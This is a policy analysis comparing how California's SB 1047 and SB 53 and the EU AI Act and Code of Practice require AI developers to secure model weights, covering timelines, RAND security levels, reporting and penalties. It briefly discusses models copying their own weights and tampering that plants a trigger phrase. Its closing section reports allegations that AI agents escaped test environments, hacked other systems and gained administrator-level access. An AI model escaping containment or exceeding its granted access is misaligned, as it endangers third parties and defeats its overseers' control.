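SB 53 requires a framework to cover "unreleased model weights" but does not define "unreleased". The duty clearly ends when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It should continue when the developer only offers the model through an online service, because customers receive the model's answers while the weights stay on the company's machines and remain as valuable to a thief as before. The provision on weights also does not use "deploy", the law's defined term for making a model available to others. This case is less clear, however, because a developer that starts such a service must give the model's "release date" in its transparency report, which could imply that the weights are released too.

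SB 53's duty can also lapse while the weights are still secret. If a developer's group earns $500 million or less in one calendar year, the developer stops being a large frontier developer on the following 1 January and no longer needs a framework. The duty could therefore end just when a company in financial trouble is cutting its security staff.

SB 1047 set no end date for the security duty. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies downloaded by the public. It would probably still have applied to a model that the developer withdrew from sale but kept in storage. The developer would have had to send California's Attorney General a yearly compliance statement only while the model was in commercial or public use or available for it, but the bill put no such limit on the protections.

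The EU guidelines leave it unclear whether the duty covers stored models, because the European Commission describes a model's lifecycle as its development, market availability and use. The Code of Practice is clearer, since signatories to its security chapter commit to protecting a model's weights until they are securely deleted or publicly available for download. The provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk must still assess and limit the model's other risks. If a thief posts the weights on a public website, the security commitment seems to end, since the wording does not require that the developer publish them. If the thief keeps the copy private, the commitment continues and remains useful, because a second thief could do further harm.

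A provider can also leave the EU regime by persuading the Commission that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end when it informs the provider that it agrees. If the Commission designated the model because of the model's abilities or impact, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no such reassessment request for a model that entered the class through its training compute and has since fallen behind other models.

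### Models weaker than an open one

The Code partly makes up for this by exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, because a more capable one is freely available.

Suppose the best open-weight model ranks above the example's model on an index that combines many tests. If that ranking alone decides whether the duty applies, the Code does not require the developer to protect the model's weights, even though training used eleven times the EU's compute threshold.

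However, a model that trails overall can still lead in a dangerous ability. If the open model's developer removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, the open model might score 80% on a hacking test while the example's model scores 90%. A thief who wanted to break into computer networks might then prefer to steal the example's model. But anyone can train the open model further and perhaps restore some of what its developer removed, so the 80% score may understate the hacking ability that is freely available.

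Signatories accept that the Code's commitments are meant to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The exemption should therefore apply only if the open model is at least as strong as the closed one in every ability that makes the closed one dangerous. A developer that relied on an overall ranking of the two models could leave a dangerous model unprotected.

The exemption is also awkward to apply during training, because every new model is at first weaker than the best open-weight model. If each checkpoint were judged on its current capabilities, the developer of a future frontier model could leave it unguarded for weeks, then need full security on the day it matched the open model. The Commission treats all stages of development as one model, which counts against judging checkpoints separately. A developer would do better to compare the open model with the finished model it expects to produce.

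The AI Act itself contains no such exemption. A provider that has not signed the Code would have to persuade the Commission that weak protection, or none, is "adequate" for a model less capable than one that is free to download.

### A run that passes the threshold unexpectedly

Training plans change. A developer may extend a run that is going well, add more reinforcement learning than it intended, or miscount.

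Suppose a provider plans to train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold of 10^25, and near the end of training decides to add 2 × 10^24. It now knows the total will pass the threshold, so it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. With 20,000 H100 chips at the example's utilisation, however, the total passes the threshold about a day and a half after the original plan is complete. The Commission applies the duties for models with systemic risk from that moment, with no grace period. Adequate security could therefore be due well before the notice, and about forty days before the Code's deadline for the framework.

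Suppose the developer in the example planned only the pre-training and decided on day 91 to add reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, it would become a frontier developer that day, because it would then intend for the first time to pass 10^26 operations, and it would need a framework immediately. It would have had no duties under SB 53 during the first 90 days, although the weights were on its machines throughout. If it passed the threshold only because it had miscounted, it would become a frontier developer on day 147, when it had actually used that much computing power.

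This approach is fair to developers who plan honestly, because it does not punish them for what they could not foresee. But it rewards developers for leaving the later stages of training undecided, and outsiders will find it hard to prove what a company intended. The best evidence may be the company's budget and its contracts for computing time. For example, a company that has reserved 20,000 chips for 163 days would struggle to argue that it planned to stop on day 90.

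SB 1047 had no rule for developers that changed their plans after training started. The bill's text in AGORA let a developer rely on its own reasonable assessment of cost, but had no similar wording for the number of operations. If reinforcement learning counted towards the threshold, a developer that decided on day 91 to use it, and crossed the threshold as a result, would already have missed the deadline, which was before training started. A court might have softened this by applying the duty only to models that the developer could have expected to be covered. Otherwise, even a developer that planned to stay just below the threshold would have had good reason to secure its weights before training.

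## What security each law demands

None of the three laws lists specific defences that every developer must install. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protection and left courts to decide what that meant. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its own security practices and follow them. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of protection, and the Code of Practice describes one way to provide it.

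No final text specifies a security level either. The last column of this table estimates the level on RAND's scale that each duty would require in practice.

| Duty | Standard | Likely security level |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, had it become law | Reasonable protections suited to the model's risks | SL3, rising towards SL4 for the most dangerous models |
| SB 53 | The developer's own published practices | Hardly any minimum; SL1 at most |
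| AI Act without the Code | Adequate protection | Open, because it depends on the model's risks |
| Code of Practice | Protection against attackers whom the provider names | About SL3, and higher if the provider should expect attacks by states |

### SB 1047: reasonable protections

According to the bill's text in AGORA, a developer had to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". An administrative protection might be a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights. Encryption is a technical protection, and a guarded server room is a physical one. The protections had to prevent unauthorised access to the model, its misuse and unsafe modifications after training. They also had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

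An advanced persistent threat is an attacker with great expertise and resources who can combine several methods, such as hacking, physical entry and deception. Such attackers typically try to establish themselves inside an organisation's computer systems to extract information or do damage, immediately or later. A foreign intelligence service that spends a year working its way into one AI company clearly qualifies, but a criminal who sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of companies does not. The bill's definition does not mention states, so a rich and patient criminal group could also qualify.

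Developers did not have to defeat every such attacker. Suppose an intelligence service had stolen the example's model through a software flaw that nobody else knew about. If the developer had encrypted the weights, limited access to a few people and watched for unusual copying, a court would probably have found its protections reasonable. But if the service had bribed one of 300 engineers who could each copy the weights unobserved, the developer would have struggled to defend itself, because bribery is an obvious method for the kind of attacker named in the bill.

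The bill gave courts some guidance. Developers had to consider industry best practices and advice from bodies such as NIST, the US agency whose security standards many companies follow. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to weigh four factors, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's written safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
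- whether it was better or worse than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

The clause on cybersecurity speaks of "reasonable" protections and not of "reasonable care", but a court would probably have looked at the same factors.

The comparison with other developers could have kept the standard low. Only a few companies train such models, and if all of them underinvest in security, weak protection looks normal. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A developer at SL2 could have argued that it matched its peers. However, RAND designed SL2 against opportunistic criminals and excluded insiders entirely, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system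 at that level. SL2 would therefore have been hard to call reasonable under a bill that explicitly mentioned sophisticated attackers.

SL3 therefore seems the likely minimum, and it is the lowest level at which RAND expects the security team to have concrete experience with advanced persistent threats. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a court might have expected much of what SL4 requires. It could hardly have demanded SL5, which RAND considered unachievable in 2024, even with the best products on the market.

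The standard would also have become more specific once a state agency began issuing yearly guidance on the developer's duties, consistent with NIST's guidance, which it was to do by 2027. Until then, developers would have had to decide for themselves how much security was enough, and would have learned whether they were right only if the state sued them.

### SB 53: the developer's own practices

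*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect the developer's unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

This wording covers dishonest employees as well as hackers. It also covers tampering, such as secretly altering the weights so that the model misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain phrase. But it doesn't cover someone who breaks into the developer's machines and runs the model there without the usual filters, because they neither transfer nor modify the weights. SB 1047 would have covered this, because its wording included unauthorised access and misuse.

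SB 53 does not require a developer's security practices to be "reasonable", "adequate" or anything similar. The developer must describe in its framework how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but it chooses which ones to adopt and how far to follow them.

The law arguably requires a small minimum of security. It defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the practices the framework describes must "secure" the weights. A document stating that the weights sit on an unprotected server would meet neither requirement, but one promising passwords, encryption and an access log, roughly what an average technology company has, would probably pass.

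### The argument over self-written standards

Critics can object that such a law rewards modest promises. Suppose one developer promises to protect its weights against opportunistic criminals, and does. Another promises to protect them against intelligence services, but completes only two thirds of the measures it listed. The second developer's weights are much safer, but only that developer has broken the law. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less, or to promise only something vague, such as "appropriate safeguards".

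SB 53 does little to prevent vague frameworks. SB 1047 required a protocol detailed and objective enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 has no such requirement, even though the legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting". A developer may also weaken its promises later without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

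The case for SB 53 is that developers could break their voluntary promises without penalty. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who see the company ignoring its promises can cite the framework. Rivals, journalists and customers can compare frameworks, and a company whose promises are plainly weaker than its competitors' may have to explain why.

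Flexibility has value too, because security methods change quickly. A legislature that had fixed a list of measures in 2025 might have had to amend it every year. RAND also acknowledges that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular needs.

But public disclosure works less well for security than for most other things a company discloses. A developer cannot publish the details of its defences without helping attackers, and SB 53 rightly allows it to redact them. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can learn what a developer is trying to achieve, but seldom whether its defences work. They also learn little from experience, since a developer may not notice a theft.

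Commercial pressure is also weak, because the people a stolen model might harm are mostly not the developer's customers. A bank that buys access to a model cares about the security of its own data, but has less reason to care whether a thief could copy the weights and use them to attack a power station in another country. RAND makes a similar point about frameworks that let each organisation define its own security requirements. Organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need, which becomes a problem when society bears the losses rather than the organisations themselves.

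Another RAND study looked at how high-risk sectors, including the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, enforce security standards. It found that a security regime needs capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. SB 53 provides for enforcement but leaves companies to set their own security requirements.

The reply to the critics is therefore only partly right. SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to quietly abandon its promises or lie about keeping them, but it helps little if the promises were weak to begin with. The legislature seems to have known this, since it wrote in its findings that the act aims at transparency and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A small addition requiring developers to name the attackers their defences are meant to stop would have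 made the published frameworks far more useful. The EU's Code of Practice includes this requirement.

### The EU: adequate protection and a Security Goal

The AI Act itself gives little detail. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, including the building and machines that hold it. Recital 115 adds algorithms, servers and data sets, and suggests measures such as access controls and cybersecurity policies, "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A court could use that phrase to interpret "adequate", which would make the duty stricter for more dangerous models.

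Providers can show that their protection is adequate by following the Code of Practice, by complying with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the Commission has requested for this purpose) once the EU has published one, or by showing the Commission that they have other adequate means. Under the Act, only compliance with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a provider has met the duties the standard covers. The Commission could therefore in principle find a provider's security inadequate even though the provider had signed the Code.

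The Code's security rules are in Commitment 6 of its Safety and Security Chapter. Signatories commit to enough protection to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable".

First, the provider sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the provider should expect, taking into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models. If the example's developer expects its model to be very good at breaking into computer networks, it should assume that intelligence services will want a copy and include them in its Security Goal.

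Second, the provider implements measures that meet the goal. These must include the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code or equivalents. For some of the Appendix 4 measures, the table shows the level at which RAND's benchmarks first list something similar. The matches are approximate because the two documents use different wording and levels of detail.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | Closest security level |
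|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a physical key | SL1 |
| A registry of every device and location that stores weights | SL2 |
| Encryption of weights in storage and transport, with the keys in secure hardware | SL2 |
| Regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or devices | SL3 |
| Few people with direct access to the weights, and hardened interfaces for everyone else | SL3 |
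| Background checks and training against insider threats | SL3 |
| Confidential computing, "as appropriate" | SL4 |
| Periodic tests of employees' integrity | SL4 |

Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer helps because the chip needs them decrypted. Special hardware decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the processor, so even the machine's administrator cannot copy them. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for everyday use. The words "as appropriate" leave providers room to argue that the technology is still not ready.

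A hardened interface lets an employee use the weights without being able to take them. For example, a researcher might send questions to the model and receive answers while software limits how much data can leave the machine per hour. An ordinary day's answers fit within the limit, but extracting a weights file of several terabytes would take months.

The appendix also covers possible insider threats from the model itself. Providers must run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to another machine. They must also check the training data for signs of tampering.

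In other respects, the appendix is less demanding than its SL4 items might suggest. It lists independent outside security reviews under an objective that applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", whereas RAND requires external reviews from SL2 up. The appendix also does not mention two of RAND's main requirements for SL3. One is a second, independent layer of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights. The other is control over the whole supply chain, which RAND extends even to a data centre's air conditioners.

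A provider that implemented only the measures in Appendix 4 would fall somewhat short of SL3, because strong measures elsewhere do not make up for these omissions. But the Code requires measures that meet the Security Goal, and those in the appendix are only some of them. A provider whose goal includes protection against capable criminal groups would have to fill the gaps itself.

Each item in the appendix pairs an objective with a measure, and a provider may replace the measure if the replacement still achieves the objective. For example, one objective is to reduce the risk of infection from portable storage devices, and the measure is a policy on their use. A company whose computers have no ports for such devices could reasonably do without the policy. This approach is less rigid than a fixed list, but the objectives still keep providers from ignoring a whole type of attack, which SB 53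 lets them do.

### How SL3 disappeared from the Code

Earlier drafts of the Code were more specific. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by independent experts, committed signatories to security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged them to work towards SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal the weights. The experts explained that they named a level because respondents to the first draft wanted more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on their choice.

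The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept SL3 but changed it from a benchmark to a goal. Signatories now had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". This gave providers more freedom over how they reached the level, because a goal describes the attackers to be stopped rather than listing the measures to take. The draft also put more weight on SL4 and SL5, higher goals that signatories would commit to achieving as specified in the detailed measures.

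The final Code's security provisions do not mention SL3 or RAND. This change also appears in a sample framework that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes for developers to adapt. The version based on the third draft called for "at least RAND SL3 security goals". METR (2025) updated the sample for the final Code in August 2025, and the matching line now refers to threat actors instead.

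Both drafts also described the outside attackers as well resourced and motivated, but the final Code refers only to "non-state external threats". That phrase covers both a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool and a crime syndicate with a hundred employees, so a provider could claim to have included such threats in its Security Goal while preparing only for the weaker ones. The drafts also covered valuable information besides the weights, such as unreleased research insights and, in the third draft, training data and code, whereas Appendix 4 of the final Code is mainly about the weights.

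The drafters did not publicly explain why they dropped the level. Their statement on the final text mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints only in general terms. There are reasonable arguments for the change. RAND wrote that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and would need corrections over time. Its experts disagreed about the details of SL3, which some thought slightly too strict or too lenient. A European regulator might also hesitate to tie legal compliance to a scale that an American research organisation could revise or abandon.

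Even so, removing SL3 from the Code took away its clearest standard for judging a provider's security. The Commission could have compared that security with a published list and asked about each difference. Now it must first argue about which attackers the provider should have expected, and then about whether the defences would stop them.

The final Code does list more measures against insiders than the second draft, which had only background checks and training. There is also a good argument that the Security Goal still requires SL3. SL3 is the level for crime syndicates and insiders, and the Code requires every provider to consider both non-state attackers and insiders. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less. On that reading, a provider that prepared only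 for amateurs would not have an adequate Security Goal. The text supports this interpretation but does not require it, and the Commission has not yet settled the point in its guidance.

### Compute triggers the duty, capability sets its strength

In the EU, training compute largely determines whether a provider has a security duty, but the required level of security depends mostly on the model's capabilities. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations cannot tell from that number whether locked doors are enough or whether it needs a data centre that could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

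Under the Code, the provider's framework divides each systemic risk into tiers, which the provider must define by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, the tiers might be models that help a beginner write simple malicious code, models that speed up an expert, and models that can break into a well-defended network alone. The framework also describes, at a high level, the security needed once a model reaches each tier. The provider then tests its model. If the risk from theft is not acceptable at the tier the model has reached, the provider must improve its security or take other measures before going any further with the model.

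Suppose that the example's model, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, can hack at an expert level. A competitor uses the same amount of compute but removes material on hacking and biology from its training data, and its model shows few dangerous abilities in tests. Both companies have the security duty, but the first should prepare for attacks by states, while the second may be able to justify preparing only for criminals and insiders. A third company uses better training methods to produce a model that hacks as well as the first with 2 × 10^25 operations. This model needs the same protection as the first, although it was trained with less than a fifth of the compute. If the third company had needed only 9 × 10^24 operations, it would have had no security duty unless the Commission designated the model.

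California's SB 1047 and SB 53 tie security to a model's risks and capabilities more loosely. SB 1047 would have covered models based on their compute and cost, with the reasonable protections for each depending on its risks. SB 53 requires developers to describe their capability thresholds and the mitigations they apply when a model reaches them. But it lists weight security separately, so a developer can promise the same protection for every frontier model, whatever its capabilities.

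Tying the required security to a model's capability saves money on models that few people would want to steal. Providers and the Commission also do not have to treat every model above a fairly low compute threshold as a target for spies. A fixed SL3 requirement would have applied to all of these models except those less capable than an open-weight model.

Tying security requirements to a model's capabilities brings back the timing problem that compute was supposed to solve. The Code addresses this by basing the Security Goal on *expected* capabilities as well as current ones, though it lets providers introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable.

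Staging makes sense for measures that a provider can add quickly. The developer in the example could safely wait until day 60, when the model starts to become useful, to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. But if it waited until then to start installing specialised hardware for every connection to the weights, which RAND lists at SL4, it could not expect to finish before training ends on day 163. RAND advises organisations that must climb several levels in a few years to start the slowest measures early, while they are still completing the easier ones.

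The security of the weights in the first months therefore depends on the provider's forecast. The Code requires the provider's framework to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. A provider that expects to reach the next tier in two years can put off the expensive security work. If it reaches that tier in six months instead, it will be protecting the new model's weights with defences built for a less dangerous model.

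## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

A regulator can act on weak security only if an auditor, an employee, a journalist or the developer reveals it. SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit and a report within three days of discovering a dangerous theft. SB 53 relies more on published documents and on employees who report problems. The European Commission can demand information and impose much larger fines, but its powers are better suited to testing models than to inspecting data centres.

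### SB 1047: auditors and a signature

From January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor once a year. According to the bill's text in AGORA, the auditor could see unredacted documents and had to report any breaches of the developer's duties, including the duty to protect the weights. The auditor also had to assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to enforce it. The developer had to publish a redacted report, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one. Auditors who knowingly misled readers also risked civil penalties.

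With yearly audits, a model's weights could go through their whole development without an outside check. If the developer in the example had an audit a month before training began, the next would fall around day 335, but training ends on day 163. The state's binding audit rules were not due until 2027, and until then auditors would have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

SB 1047 also required a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer had to explain how they had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed and which tests supported the statement. The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer first used the model for anything beyond training and evaluation. If the developer in the example starts using its model internally on day 164, its first statement is due by day 194. Signing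 the statement would make it harder for an executive to claim later that they hadn't been told about the state of the company's security.

The bill let the Attorney General sue over any violation and ask for a court order or damages. The large civil penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If an auditor had found that hundreds of people could copy the weights but nobody had yet done so, the Attorney General could have asked a court to make the developer fix the problem, but would have had to show that the weakness was itself an imminent risk to obtain a penalty as well.

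### SB 53: published promises and employees

SB 53 does not require audits. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its mitigations work, but it need not hire any. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries need not mention theft by an outsider, because that is not a risk of internal use.

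Outsiders can compare a developer's promises with what it visibly does, so they can notice when a promised document is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published certain risk assessments it had committed to publishing. But nobody outside a company could tell if 300 engineers had access to weights that its framework restricts to 20.

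Employees can notice breaches, and SB 53 protects some of those who report them. The act defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to it. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

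A security engineer who guards the weights probably qualifies for whistleblower protection under California's AI law, but a researcher who happens to see how easily colleagues can copy them may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

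The gap matters more for employees who report a danger that breaks no law, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute in place for those who report a breach of the law. If a developer promised only passwords and an access log in its framework, a researcher who warned the state that spies could easily get past them would have no violation to report and might have no protection.

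Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. They apply to a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

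SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents. It also does not define what counts as one violation, so a developer that left the same weakness open for 100 days might have committed one violation or 100.

### The EU: documents, evaluations and fines

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives some information without requesting it. Under the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories notify the office of their framework and report the measures they have implemented. If a provider has not signed, the Commission may have to request almost everything beyond the notice about training compute.

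Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission its main supervisory powers. The Commission can require a provider to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the market.

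Article 92 lets the Commission access a model through programming interfaces, source code and other technical means, but does not mention inspecting premises. An evaluation of this kind is a good way to find out whether a model can write malicious code, but is poorly suited to finding out who can enter the server room. The Commission will therefore depend heavily on documents to judge a provider's security, though it can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

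The power to order improvements is also poorly suited to enforcing the cybersecurity duty. Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of providers and their representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. The Commission can still request better security as a way to reduce risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Withdrawing the model from the market would put pressure on the provider but would not affect a stolen copy.

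Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching its duties, without first conducting an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. Before setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code.

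These powers are only useful if the Commission has enough experts to use them. In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruit technical specialists faster. They also saw gaps in legal protections for whistleblowers and asked for a dedicated reporting channel, which the AI Office opened that November.

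### A theft before release

Suppose the developer in the example starts using its finished model internally on day 164. It has promised in its framework that only 20 people can copy the weights, each with a colleague's approval, but 300 engineers can copy them without anyone's approval. On day 200, one of them takes a bribe from a criminal group and hands over a copy. The developer finds out on day 230. Nobody has been harmed, and the model is not yet on sale.

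**SB 1047.** If reinforcement learning counted towards the bill's threshold, the developer would probably have had to report the theft. The bill required a report when a theft of weights "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The example's model can hack at an expert level, so its theft by criminals very likely meets that test. The developer had 72 hours to report, starting when it learned of the incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief in one. It might argue that nobody can demonstrate a higher risk until the thieves try to use the model, but if it waited for that, it could miss the deadline. The report would have reached the Attorney General by day 233.

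A penalty would have been less certain. A court might have hesitated to fine a developer over the theft of its own property, even though the listed harms include "theft or misappropriation of property" and the developer's poor controls made this theft possible. The state's better argument would have been that a criminal group with such a model was an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For $157 million of computing time, those maximums are about $16 million and $47 million.

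**SB 53.** The developer does not have to report the theft, because stealing a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither deadline applies to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. If the criminals later used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the duty to report would begin when the developer discovered that the theft had led to the death. The developer might never connect the attack with its model, and the state would in any case have lost months in which it could have warned likely targets.

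The developer has still broken its own framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Telling the public after the theft that it was following the framework could be a second violation. But the Attorney General can sue only after learning of the breach, and SB 53 gives the developer no reason to mention it.

Companies face attempted intrusions constantly, and an office flooded with minor reports could miss the serious ones. A reporting rule could therefore reasonably exclude failed attempts and thefts of harmless models, but not the theft of a dangerous model, which is rare and cannot be undone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

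**EU.** A signatory to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

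A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice can more easily argue that it need not report a theft of model weights. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft that has caused none of the other harms qualifies only if the loss of a valuable secret counts as serious harm to property.

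The maximum fine is 3% of €2 billion, or €60 million. The Commission would have to show that the provider was at least negligent, which should be easy when 300 people could copy the weights unobserved. It is less clear whether the security duty applied before release, because the Act exempts research and development.

| | SB 1047, had it become law | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the theft | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | None | Within five days, to the AI Office, if the provider signed the Code |
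| Maximum penalty for a first violation | About $16 million | $1 million | €60 million |
| Maximum for a laboratory without revenue | About $16 million | None | €15 million |
| Other remedies | Court orders and damages | None for the Attorney General in the act itself | Risk-reduction measures; limits on access to the model |

The expected penalties are lower than these maximums because a regulator may not discover a violation. Suppose proper access controls would have cost $10 million, and a regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering their absence and winning the maximum penalty. The expected penalty is then about $3 million under SB 1047, $200,000 under SB 53 and €12 million in the EU. A developer that cared only about penalties would install the controls only because of EU law. Most developers also want to keep a $157 million model from rivals and avoid an embarrassing lawsuit,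 but those motives exist without any law, and SB 53 adds little to them. The chance of discovery is also probably lower under SB 53 than under the other two, since it requires neither an audit nor a report of this theft.

### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200) and its public nuisance law (Civil Code, section 3494), neither of which is part of SB 53. The state had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

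The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to the complaint. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the civil penalties would total only $400,000. A court that counted every misled customer separately could impose far more, but the court orders, including the surrender of profits, would probably matter more than the penalties.

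The suit is about how OpenAI tested and monitored its models and whether it misled the public about this, not about stolen weights. The allegation closest to weight security is that experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. An intruder with that access might be able to reach a model's weights.

The case also shows how much a regulator without audits depends on the company it is investigating. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. The Attorney General served a subpoena on 30 September, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) mentions wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.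 An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. Reuters reported in early December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. These inquiries, too, concern containment rather than the theft of weights, but they could affect weight security because the isolation that keeps an agent inside a test environment also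 makes it harder for the agent to send weights out. If the Commission decides what counts as adequate isolation, providers will learn something about what "adequate" means in Article 55.

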